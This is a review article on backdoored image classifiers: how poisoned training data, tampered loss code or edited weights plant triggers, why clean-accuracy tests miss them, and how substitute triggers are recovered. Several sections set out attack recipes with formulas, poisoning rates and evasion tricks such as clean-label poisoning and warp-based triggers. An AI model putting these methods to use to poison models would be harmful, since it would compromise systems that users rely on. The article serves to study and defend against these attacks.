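# Backdoored Image Classifiers: Whether a Poisoned Model Can Be Trusted, and How Backdoors Are Detected and Removed

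## What a backdoor in an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone planted in the classifier. When a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture, the classifier returns the label the attacker wants (the target class), whatever else the picture shows. On pictures without the trigger, it behaves normally, or nearly so. Attackers have the opportunity to plant backdoors because many users pay another company to do the training, download a finished model, or train on pictures from sources that nobody has checked.

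### How a classifier learns the wrong rule

Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label from a picture through a series of layers. The input is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces a probability for every label, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability.

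A training program sets the network's weights using a large collection of labelled pictures. For each picture, it computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the given label, and then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss is calculated from the given label, a false label pushes the network towards the false answer as strongly as a correct label would push it towards the right one.

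Suppose a training set holds 10,000 photographs of road signs, and an attacker pastes a small yellow square onto 500 of the stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit". The other 9,500 photographs still teach the network to recognise signs in the usual way. Except for the yellow square, the altered photographs look like the many stop signs still labelled "stop". To reach a low loss on the whole set, the network therefore has to recognise signs by their shape and colour and also let the square override the result. The trained network will classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, even if that sign was never in the training set.

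Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, carried out an attack of this kind and gave the field its standard example. Their network found and classified road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera, using a US dataset of 8,612 images in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and it read 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. A picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower worked slightly better as triggers, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (That was a single sign, so it shows that the attack can work on a physical object and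 says little about how often.)

Average accuracy slightly understates the harm the backdoors did to performance on some signs. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the bomb, while accuracy on warning signs rose a little and partly offset the drop. In an earlier experiment by Gu and colleagues on handwritten digits, the error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The trigger could be one bright pixel in a corner, and the attack worked even when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

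### The formal statement and the measures

Write f for the classifier, x for an ordinary picture, y for its correct label, B for the function that adds the trigger and t for the target class. A perfect backdoor satisfies two equations:

f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = t.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slightly more general form, in which the wrong answer may depend on the right one. For instance, a poisoned digit reader might read every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 5. Real models satisfy neither equation on every picture, so researchers report the percentage of pictures on which each one holds. The terms below recur throughout the literature.

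| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | The share of ordinary, trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly | 89.3% for the yellow-square road-sign network |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of test images that go to the target class once the trigger is present | 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square |
| Poisoning rate | The share of training images that the attacker has altered | 100 altered images in a set of 50,000 make 0.2% |
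| Activations | The numbers a network computes internally for a given input | In the poisoned road-sign networks, a few groups of units in a late layer became active only when the sticker was present |
| Adversarial example | An input that someone has changed slightly, by calculation, so that a model misclassifies it | A stop sign overlaid with faint computed noise, which an honest network labels "speed limit" |
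| AUC | The chance that a detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Ten poisoned and ten clean models form 100 pairs; if the poisoned model scores higher in 80 of them, the AUC is 0.8 |

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) calculates the attack success rate (ASR) using only test images from outside the target class, since a model that labels a bird "bird" is not responding to a trigger. Including target-class images raises the ASR measured without a trigger. In face-recognition experiments with ten people, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) reports an ASR of about 10% with no trigger, which is roughly what one would expect if a tenth of the pictures show the target person.

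Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which also produce wrong answers on demand. Gu and colleagues treat adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas an attacker adds a backdoor on purpose. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that a single calculated pattern can make an untouched network misclassify most pictures, while the usual backdoor attack requires altering both the model and the picture. A pattern that fools a poisoned model may therefore work without triggering the backdoor, and experiments have to rule this out.

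### What a trigger can look like

The yellow square is a patch, which replaces the pixels in one spot and leaves the rest unchanged. The patched image is B(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where p is the pattern and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A fixed patch is simple to plant, but people can see it, and a defender has a reasonable chance of finding it by looking for one small pattern that works on every picture.

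A blended trigger spreads a faint second image p over the whole picture x, so that B(x) = (1 − α)·x + α·p for some small α. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried such triggers on face recognition, including a pair of glasses laid over the face. They assumed the attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data, and reached an ASR above 90% with only about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of about 600,000, less than 0.01%.

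The WaNet attack of Nguyen and Tran uses a very slight warp of the image as its trigger, without adding anything to the picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the poisoned network had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. People who inspected the pictures misjudged 28.0% of them, against 2.6% to 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger. Plain poisoning was not enough, because the networks learned to rely on pixel-level traces of the warping process. The researchers therefore also trained on randomly warped pictures with correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would set off the backdoor.

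The trigger can also differ from image to image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to generate a separate trigger for every image. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.32% and the classifier's clean accuracy was 94.65%. When they put one image's trigger on another image, the classifier still gave the correct label 88.16% of the time, so a defender who recovers one trigger learns rather little about the others.

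All of these changes are made digitally. Wenger and colleagues instead used everyday objects as triggers, photographing ten volunteers wearing items such as sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and temporary tattoos. With a quarter of the training pictures poisoned, sunglasses reached 100% on both clean accuracy and ASR in two of three network designs. Clip-on earrings reached an ASR of only 69% and 58% in those two designs and lowered clean accuracy to 92% and 89%, apparently because face recognisers depend on the middle of the face and make little use of its edge. The attacks required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data, which is a large share for an attacker to control, and the test covered only ten people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a related attack whose trigger already occurs in ordinary pictures, such as a car in a rare colour. Nobody then has to alter the input when the model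 is in use, and a user could set off the backdoor by accident.

### Changed labels and unchanged labels

The poisoned pictures in the road-sign experiment are fairly easy to catch because their labels are false. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 or so images with the worst-fitting labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of that size would contain fewer than one on average.

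In a clean-label attack, a more careful attacker leaves the labels alone and adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. The simplest form of this attack mostly fails. At 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues found only one class in which the attack success rate exceeded 50%. When a picture of a bird is labeled "bird", the network can learn to classify it from its usual features without relying on the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the pictures slightly to make those features harder to use, so that the trigger became the easier cue.

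*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that attacks that leave labels unchanged generally need a higher poisoning rate and achieve a lower attack success rate. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) is an exception, as it alters 0.05% of the training data or less. Defenders have been slow to respond to attacks of this kind. *SoK* (2025), by Abad, Krček and colleagues, reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that the vast majority tested only against attacks with false labels.

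### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Poisoning the data requires the least from the attacker, who only has to get some pictures into the training set. The victim then trains the model. This is a realistic risk when people collect training images from the open internet.

Someone who can tamper with the training has more options. A company that trains networks for customers can change the training in any way, provided the network passes the customer's accuracy test. The attacker in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's study has much less access and only alters the code that computes the loss. During training, this code makes copies of the pictures with the trigger added, and adds the loss on those copies to the ordinary loss. The attacker never sees the training data or the finished model, and checking the stored training set would not reveal the attack, because the poisoned pictures are never stored.

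An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin took trained networks, found internal units that contributed little to the normal answers, and strengthened their connections so that the units responded to the trigger and raised the target class's score. They report an ASR of at least 96% across four datasets, with a loss of less than 3% in accuracy, and they did not need the original training data. According to *BridgeHammer* (2026), earlier work showed that flipping a single bit in the stored weights can be enough to create a backdoor in some models. *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that the reported successes of attacks that flip bits through faults in a computer's memory typically reflect one favourable result on one device and do not carry over to other memory chips.

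### What an inspector has to work with

A team that trained its own network still has the training data and can search it for odd labels, as Turner and colleagues did. A firm that downloaded a model usually has the weights and perhaps a few hundred clean images, so it can read the activations, look for patterns that behave like triggers, or retrain the network. A customer of an online service can only send in images and see the outputs. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed start from a trained model, when the attack may already have succeeded.

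Anyone with some labelled pictures can measure clean accuracy, even if they can only query the model. Measuring the ASR requires the trigger, which normally only the attacker has. Most published ASR figures come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

### Four questions about trust

"Can this model be trusted?" is too vague to test. The evidence helps answer four narrower questions, and their answers can differ for the same model.

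An attacker has good reason to make the model accurate on ordinary images, since a customer would reject a poor model. However, the losses on speed-limit signs show that a model with good average accuracy can still perform worse on particular classes.

People who don't know the attacker's trigger may still be able to exploit a backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report alternative triggers that look nothing like the original and produce the same wrong answer. They dispute the comparison Chen and colleagues make between a trigger and a password, in which a different pair of glasses does not work. If the comparison held in general, only someone who knew the trigger could exploit a poisoned model.

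Testing on clean images will not reveal whether a model is poisoned, as Gu and colleagues stressed, so a detector has to look for some other sign. Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used detector, searches for an unusually small pattern that makes the model assign every image to one class. Hong and colleagues doubt that any detector could catch every backdoor, because an attacker who knows how it works can edit the model's weights to evade it. Their analogy with malicious code in ordinary software supports this view but does not prove it.

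*Is the model safe after repair?* Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their poisoned US network on clean Swedish road signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, while a counterpart trained without poisoned data scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so some of the backdoor had survived. The retraining was meant to teach a new task and left the early layers untouched, which makes it a weak test of deliberate repair. Such a repair is hard to judge because a low ASR afterwards shows only that the trigger used in the test has stopped working.

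## What accuracy tests on ordinary images show about a poisoned model

Attackers expect a buyer to measure accuracy on ordinary images, and in most published attacks the poisoned model scores about as well as a clean model trained the same way. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, though it indicates how often the model will be wrong on images like those in the test.

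### How close the scores are

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared clean and poisoned versions of ResNet18, a widely used image network, on four photo collections. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, Tiny-ImageNet has 200, and Imagenette has ten classes of larger photographs. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for four of their ten attacks. In every poisoned model shown, the trigger worked on at least 97% of test pictures.

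| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7 | 73.3 | 59.2 | 87.7 |
| Patch trigger (BadNets) | 94.5 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 88.3 |
| Blended trigger | 94.3 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 88.6 |
| Warp trigger (WaNet) | 93.4 | 66.8 | 57.9 | 86.6 |
| Edited weights, no poisoned data (DFBA) | 94.3 | 72.0 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Some of the attacks in the study failed on some datasets. A failed attack leaves a nearly clean model, so this count includes only the 42 cases where the attack success rate was at least 90%. In 32 of these, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was at most one percentage point below the clean model's, and sometimes it was higher. Six of the ten exceptions are WaNet models, which lost at least 6.5 points on CIFAR-100.

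The smallest accuracy gaps between poisoned and clean models are probably random variation between training runs. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same clean network on CIFAR-10 five times, and its accuracy typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points from run to run. The model poisoned with the patch trigger scored 0.2 points lower than a clean one on CIFAR-10, a difference of about the same size.

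Even a large drop in accuracy is visible only to someone who has the clean counterpart for comparison. Tajalli and colleagues could see WaNet's accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 because they had trained the clean network themselves. A buyer would see only a score of 66.8% and could not tell whether poisoning had lowered it or the network was clean but slightly less accurate.

### Equal scores, different answers

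The accuracy of two classifiers limits how often they can disagree but does not determine it. Suppose each is 95% accurate on 10,000 pictures, so each makes 500 mistakes. They can disagree about a picture only if at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 1,000 pictures, or 10%, which is the sum of their error rates. They reach that maximum if their mistakes all fall on different pictures, and they never disagree if they make the same mistakes.

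If a poisoned model and a clean one disagree on 5% of ordinary pictures, the backdoor may not be the cause. The fair baseline is how often two clean models disagree when they start from different random weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 models this way. Each was about 91.7% accurate, yet any two gave different answers on about 8% of the test pictures. Starting every run from the same weights cut this to 5.7%. Also fixing the order of the training pictures eliminated the disagreement on ordinary processors, but 3.7% remained on graphics processors, because that hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly.

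It is no accident that the 8% disagreement is so close to the 8.3% error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found the same near-equality on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A short calculation shows where it comes from. For one picture, let p_k be the share of all possible training runs that answer k, and let q_k be the probability that k is the correct label. Then:

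- two independent runs disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_k²
- a single run is wrong with probability 1 − Σ p_k q_k

If 70% of runs answer "cat" on a certain kind of picture, and 70% of those pictures are cats, the runs as a group are well calibrated. In that case, the two probabilities q_k and p_k are equal. Jiang and colleagues prove the equality under a weaker calibration condition. They do not prove that trained networks meet the condition, but their measurements suggest that the networks nearly do.

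In experiments with models that differed only in starting weights or data order, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the rate at which two models disagreed. Two clean copies of a network that is 94.7% accurate should therefore disagree on about 410 to 530 of 10,000 test pictures. A poisoned model that disagreed with its clean counterpart on 450 pictures would fall within this range. To show that a backdoor had changed the model's behaviour on trigger-free pictures, a researcher would have to find clearly more disagreement than that, or a pattern in the disagreement, such as errors concentrated in one class.

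The baseline also depends on the pictures. Jiang and colleagues found that the near-equality did not hold for some combinations of training and test pictures, such as networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Outside image classification, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that the disagreement rate on one set of molecules varied by up to 5.6 points depending on which examples were in the test set. A comparison between poisoned and clean models should therefore use the same test pictures as the clean-to-clean baseline, and preferably several training runs of each.

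### What a test without activations rules out

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 ordinary pictures through a poisoned model and the backdoor never goes off. If p is the probability that it goes off on a picture from the same source, the chance of seeing no activation in 10,000 independent pictures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance equals 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the backdoor goes off on fewer than about one in 3,300 pictures from that source. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million pictures without an activation.

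In practice the tester can't count activations, because that requires knowing the trigger or at least the target class. A model with 94.5% accuracy makes 550 errors on 10,000 pictures. If those errors are spread evenly over ten classes, each class gets about 55, and three extra errors in the target class would not stand out. Someone with that knowledge could establish the 0.03% figure, but an ordinary accuracy test gives a looser bound.

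More importantly, the bound holds only for pictures from the same source as the test pictures. A backdoor can have p = 0 on ordinary pictures and still work every time the attacker adds the trigger. A larger test set from the same source makes the estimate of p more precise, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves on the attacker's pictures, which are not picked at random.

A tester is very unlikely to find the trigger by pasting random patches onto the pictures, because there are too many possible patches. Even a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, has 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 bits, which allows 2^216, or about 10^65, different patches. A machine that had tried a billion patches a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered a negligible fraction of them.

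Triggering the backdoor by accident is easier than that number suggests, because a patch rarely has to match the pattern exactly. If the backdoor responded to any patch with each of the 27 colour values in the correct half of its range, one random patch in 2^27, about 134 million, would trigger it. The chance of an accidental trigger depends mostly on how much a patch can differ from the exact pattern and still work.

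### Side-effect inputs and the distance between two tasks

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) use the term "side-effect inputs" for trigger-free images on which a poisoned model and a clean one disagree. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) set out the theory behind the term in more detail in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*. The theory treats the classifier's ordinary job and the job the attacker wants done as two tasks, and is concerned with how different they are.

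A task here is a probability distribution over pairs of a picture and a label. A scoring rule gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and the distance d between two tasks is the largest gap in average score that any scoring rule could produce between them. The distance is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks with no pairs in common.

The distance depends on four factors. The first is the backdoor's reach. A trigger that works on every road sign has a wider reach than one that works only on stop signs. The second is how unnatural the trigger is, meaning how much rarer triggered pictures are in ordinary life than the same pictures without the trigger. The third is how heavily the attacker's training uses triggered pictures, and the fourth is how much the poisoned model's outputs on them differ from a clean model's.

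Let R be the set of pictures on which the trigger works, and let B(R) be the same pictures with the trigger added. Pr denotes probability in the ordinary task.

- Reach is Pr(R).
- Rarity is κ = Pr(R) / Pr(B(R)).
- Exposure is β, the weight of triggered pictures in the backdoor task relative to Pr(R). The poisoning rate is β / (1 + β).
- Output change is Δ, which runs from 0 (the same outputs as a clean model) to 1 (completely different outputs).

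If κβ is at least 1, which means that triggered pictures are at least as common in the backdoor task as in ordinary life, the distance obeys

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(R) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(R),

where Z = 1 − Pr(B(R)) + β · Pr(R) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Tang and colleagues tested a patch on CIFAR-10 that made the network label cars as aeroplanes. They added 500 poisoned pictures to 5,000 ordinary pictures of cars, so β = 0.1. Cars make up a tenth of the data, so Pr(R) is about 0.1. Using a model of what natural pictures look like, they estimated κ at about 400. With these values, the formula gives a distance of just under 0.01, whatever the value of Δ, so even the best possible judge could barely distinguish the two tasks given a single example.

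Tang and colleagues consider the ideal case, where the poisoned model differs from a clean one only on triggered pictures. They prove that the small distance between the two models then comes entirely from those pictures, so an accuracy test on pictures without the trigger can't detect any of it.

Attackers can shrink the distance further, but the trigger then works less often. When Tang and colleagues cut β from 0.1 to 0.005, the patch's success rate fell from 99.97% to 38.85%. They then designed a trigger to keep the two tasks close. At β = 0.1, its distance was a little over a third of the patch's, and it still worked 99.85% of the time. At β = 0.005, it worked 79.07% of the time.

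Real poisoned models differ from the ideal one. Reese and colleagues extend the theory to cover side-effect inputs, which add to exposure, and pictures on which a slightly altered trigger still works, which add to reach. But by the definition of a side-effect input, each of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 networks also has "side effects" on 8% of pictures relative to another, so only a rate above that baseline is evidence of a backdoor.

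Wenger and colleagues found a case where poisoning caused many more errors on trigger-free photographs. Their clean face recognisers were 99% to 100% accurate, so two of them would rarely disagree. When the trigger was a bandana worn on the neck instead of the face, accuracy on trigger-free photographs fell to 93%, 66% and 64% in three network designs, which any accuracy test would expose. The trigger still worked 72% to 95% of the time. In similar models with an earring trigger, the errors on trigger-free photographs tended to go to the target person. Wenger and colleagues suggest that such a network links some feature of the faces in the poisoned photographs to the target, and then reacts to that feature in trigger-free photographs too.

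### Ordinary pictures that set off the backdoor

Wenger and colleagues tested how often a backdoor with an everyday object as its trigger goes off by accident. They photographed their volunteers wearing 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and ran the photographs through models whose trigger was a particular bandana or pair of sunglasses. In the bandana models, more than half of the accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands of several colours were among those that set it off most often.

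The sunglasses models reacted to fewer of the accessory photographs, about 20% on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever set off the backdoor. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean training photographs, which had apparently trained the network not to react to glasses alone. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

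An attacker can use the same effect on purpose. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people wearing five other bandanas, false activations dropped sharply, though not to zero. Frequent accidental activation therefore suggests a careless attacker, but a model without it may still be poisoned. The owner can also notice accidental activations only if the test photographs include the objects that cause them. Portraits of bare-headed people, for example, can't show whether hats activate the backdoor.

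Attackers can find such photographs instead of staging them. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections, already contain pictures in which a second object can serve as the trigger once someone changes the labels. If such an object appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary pictures, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten such pictures. A backdoor that worked every time would then lower accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, no more than the difference between two training runs on clean data.

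Near-copies of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in digitally, and the real objects then set off the backdoor about as reliably as the pasted ones. For most of their triggers, the success rate stayed high when the pictures were blurred, compressed or had noise added. In another test, a network with a bandana trigger recognised it in 95% of stills from phone videos filmed in a new setting.

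An attacker can partly control how much a trigger can vary and still work. According to Reese and colleagues, an attacker can train an object detector to respond only to one specific patch, and WaNet's training on random warps serves a similar purpose. A tester who sees a suspicious cluster of errors can't be sure that a backdoor caused it, because clean models have natural triggers that nobody planted.

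### Unfamiliar pictures and small groups

Every picture in a standard accuracy test belongs to one of the classes the model was trained on. In use, a classifier also receives pictures from outside those classes, and it should be less confident about them. The usual check uses the probability of the top label to measure how familiar a picture is. The AUC here measures how well that probability separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, and 50% is no better than guessing.

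Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, built a backdoor that attacks a model's ability to tell unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. One kind of trigger makes unfamiliar pictures look familiar to the model. The other lowers the model's confidence in familiar pictures without changing the label, so the answer can stay correct even with the trigger present. Neither clean accuracy nor the usual success rate would reveal the attack. Without the triggers, the AUC was 84.1% on street scenes, 97.9% on faces and 95.3% on brain scans. With them, it fell to 2.3%, 2.7% and 1.9%, meaning the model was nearly always more confident about the unfamiliar pictures.

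Earlier attacks appear to damage this ability more than Taghavi and Mirzaei say. They write that these attacks barely affect it, but in their own tests with a BadNets patch, the AUC fell from 79.8% to 55.3% on street scenes and from 95.0% to 52.2% on faces when the trigger was present. Both results are close to guessing. A backdoor meant only to change labels can apparently also spoil the warning sign a user might rely on to catch a wrong label.

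Average accuracy can also hide harm to a small group, as it partly did with the speed-limit signs in Gu and colleagues' experiment. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes a narrower attack, in which simple changes to the weights make a face recogniser err only on specific people. In a test with 1,000 people and ten photographs of each, complete failure on one person would lower the average by 0.1 percentage points.

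Reporting accuracy separately for every class or person would catch a failure that complete. It works less well for partial failures because the groups are small. If a model classifies all ten test photographs of one person correctly, its error rate on that person's photographs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Testers can also break results down only by labelled groups, and an attacker can choose a group that nobody recorded.

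## Experiments that control a poisoned model without knowing its trigger

Accuracy tests leave out pictures designed to produce a wrong answer. The attacker can make such pictures with the original trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, argue that poisoning a classifier gives control of it to anyone who holds a copy, not just the attacker, because that person can make new patches that send pictures to the target class about as reliably as the attacker's own patch, and often more reliably.

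Sun and colleagues consider an outsider who has the model's weights and some test images, but not the trigger or the training data. They suggest that this could be anyone who uses a pretrained classifier or a cloud service. That is a little too broad, because their method calculates how each pixel affects the output, which normally requires the weights. A customer who can only submit images couldn't follow the method as described, but could paste a patch that someone else had found onto an image.

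The experiments are good evidence that someone who doesn't know a poisoned model's trigger can still control the model when the trigger is a patch. It is much less clear that the poisoning makes this possible, because researchers have also found small patches that control clean models.

### How smoothing brings out the pattern

With an ordinary network, a search for adversarial examples mostly doesn't turn up anything like the trigger, even though a picture with the trigger on it resembles an adversarial example. Ordinary networks are sensitive to tiny changes in many pixels at once, so the search ends in faint noise that means nothing to a person.

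Sun and colleagues get round this with a technique called Denoised Smoothing, which needs no retraining. They add strong random noise δ to a picture x, pass the result through a separate network D that removes noise, and classify what comes out. They repeat this with fresh noise and take the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(D(x + δ)) = c) is largest.

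Faint changes to single pixels now have almost no effect, because the random noise swamps them and the denoiser removes most of what is left. A change must survive in most of the noisy copies to alter the most common label, which favours solid areas of colour and large shapes. The search tends to add features of another class when the model is clean. With a poisoned model, it produces a patch of the trigger's colours, apparently because such a patch shifts the vote with a smaller change to the image. Sun and colleagues saw no obvious pattern when they added noise without the denoiser, and only vague traces when they attacked the unsmoothed network.

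The search must also be allowed to make large changes. Sun and colleagues measure the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared differences in colour values, and they usually allow a size of up to 20 or 60. If colour values run from 0 to 1, replacing a patch of 30 by 30 pixels changes 2,700 values, and the size of that change is at most √2,700, or about 52. A limit of 60 therefore lets the search replace a whole patch of that size, although it can also spread the change across the picture. The search has no target class. It only pushes the picture away from its correct label, and the class where the altered pictures end up is a clue to the attacker's target.

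A person then looks through the altered pictures for dense spots of unusual colour. They either crop a spot or fill a square with one colour taken from it, paste the result onto other test pictures, and count how many the model assigns to the target class. Sun and colleagues defend the manual step by arguing that a clever trigger could fool an automatic selector, and that the analyst's work is small compared with training a network. But the method has no exact rule for choosing a spot, and they concede that their own expertise may have made their results look better.

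### Results on poisoned models

The first tests used two or five classes from ImageNet, with a randomly coloured 30-by-30-pixel square as the original trigger. Sun and colleagues planted it with false labels, as in BadNets, and with two attacks that leave the labels correct, one of which was Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column is for patches cropped at random from the same altered pictures.

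| Attack | Classes | Original trigger | Best new patch | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60 | 98.80 | 20.39 |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60 | 89.20 | 11.02 |
| Hidden-trigger | 2 | 94.00 | 99.80 | 14.93 |
| Hidden-trigger | 5 | 74.55 | 82.30 | 14.32 |
| Label-consistent | 2 | 90.00 | 93.80 | 8.23 |
| Label-consistent | 5 | 58.95 | 67.90 | 18.02 |

The new patch beats the original in every row, but the comparison favours it because each figure for a new patch is the best of several that Sun and colleagues made. A shorter workshop version by Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021) shows four patches for the five-class BadNets model. They scored 66.45%, 75.90%, 85.80% and 89.20%, so one did worse than the original. The test sets were also small, with 50 images for the two-class models and 200 for the five-class ones. A lead of 16.6 points on 200 images is hard to attribute to chance, but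 the 3.8-point lead in the label-consistent two-class model is about two images.

The original triggers were also rather weak. When Sun and colleagues increased the number of classes to ten, the original trigger worked only 59.71% of the time, and the new patches did about as well or better. In the networks that Tajalli and colleagues trained, the trigger worked on at least 97% of pictures, so a new patch could hardly do better. One likely reason for the difference is that Sun and colleagues mostly retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network. The earlier layers weren't trained on the trigger, so they couldn't develop a detector for it. The last layer could build the backdoor only out of features that the network already computed, such as the presence of saturated colours, so any other patch with the same features would also set it off. If all the layers were trained on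 the trigger, the network might respond to a narrower range of patches.

The method also worked on a trigger with no striking colours. Sun and colleagues tested a black-and-white trigger on a model that separates pandas from aeroplanes, because pandas are also black and white. No coloured spots appeared, but with a larger budget of 100 they could still crop two noisy patches that look nothing like the trigger. These patches worked on 88.60% and 83.00% of pictures, compared with 75.80% for the original trigger.

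The more convincing test used models that somebody else had poisoned. The TrojAI programme published sets of clean and poisoned classifiers for testing detectors, in rounds of increasing difficulty. Sun and colleagues took 20 poisoned models from each of the first four rounds without knowing the exact triggers, and tested their patches on 500 images per model. The average success rate was 98.76% in round 0, 95.23% in round 1, 88.04% in round 2 and 82.20% in round 3. They excluded models in rounds 2 and 3 whose trigger was a photo filter, because their method makes only patches. It also doesn't directly apply to blended or warped triggers for that reason.

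Sun and colleagues tested whether the method depends on their own skill by recruiting 15 people with a computer science background and no experience with backdoors. Each person saw ten labelled examples and then judged whether each of 50 round 0 models was poisoned. The five who used smoothed adversarial examples were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who used ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for the five who had only heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model. The patches that the first group made worked on 97% of images in poisoned models and 6% in clean ones. In a group of five, one unusually careful person could shift the average by several points, but the gap between 97% and 6% is far too large for that to explain.

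So a buyer shouldn't rely on the trigger's secrecy for protection, at least when the trigger is a patch. Sun and colleagues' stronger claim that there is no such thing as a secret backdoor doesn't follow from tests on patches. It also conflicts with a theoretical result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which constructs a backdoor that nobody can feasibly use without a secret key.

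### Many working triggers from one

A year earlier, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, had reached a similar conclusion with much smaller patches. Each time they searched a poisoned CIFAR-10 model for its trigger, they found a different pattern. The patterns formed a continuous set, and many of them worked better than the attacker's trigger. The model had apparently generalised from one patch to a family of patches, much as it generalises from training images to new ones.

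Their method searches for the whole family at once. A small network G turns random numbers z into candidate triggers. It learns to lower the quantity

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · I,

where F is the probability that the poisoned model gives to the target class when the candidate is on the picture, averaged over test pictures in practice, and I estimates how varied the candidates are. The first term is zero once a candidate reaches the threshold β, for example 0.8, so better triggers bring no further reward. From then on, the second term pushes G to produce as many different working triggers as it can. The constant α sets the balance. If it is too small, G keeps returning the same few patterns, and if it is too large, many of the patterns don't work.

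Qiao and colleagues tested this on 3 by 3 pixel triggers in black and white. There are 2^9 = 512 such patterns, or 51 if rotations, mirror images and colour inversions are treated as the same. They poisoned one model with each of the 51, using 1% of the training data, and the original triggers worked 98.7% of the time on average. The recovered families of triggers had quite different shapes. A model with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between, so a family can form separate clusters.

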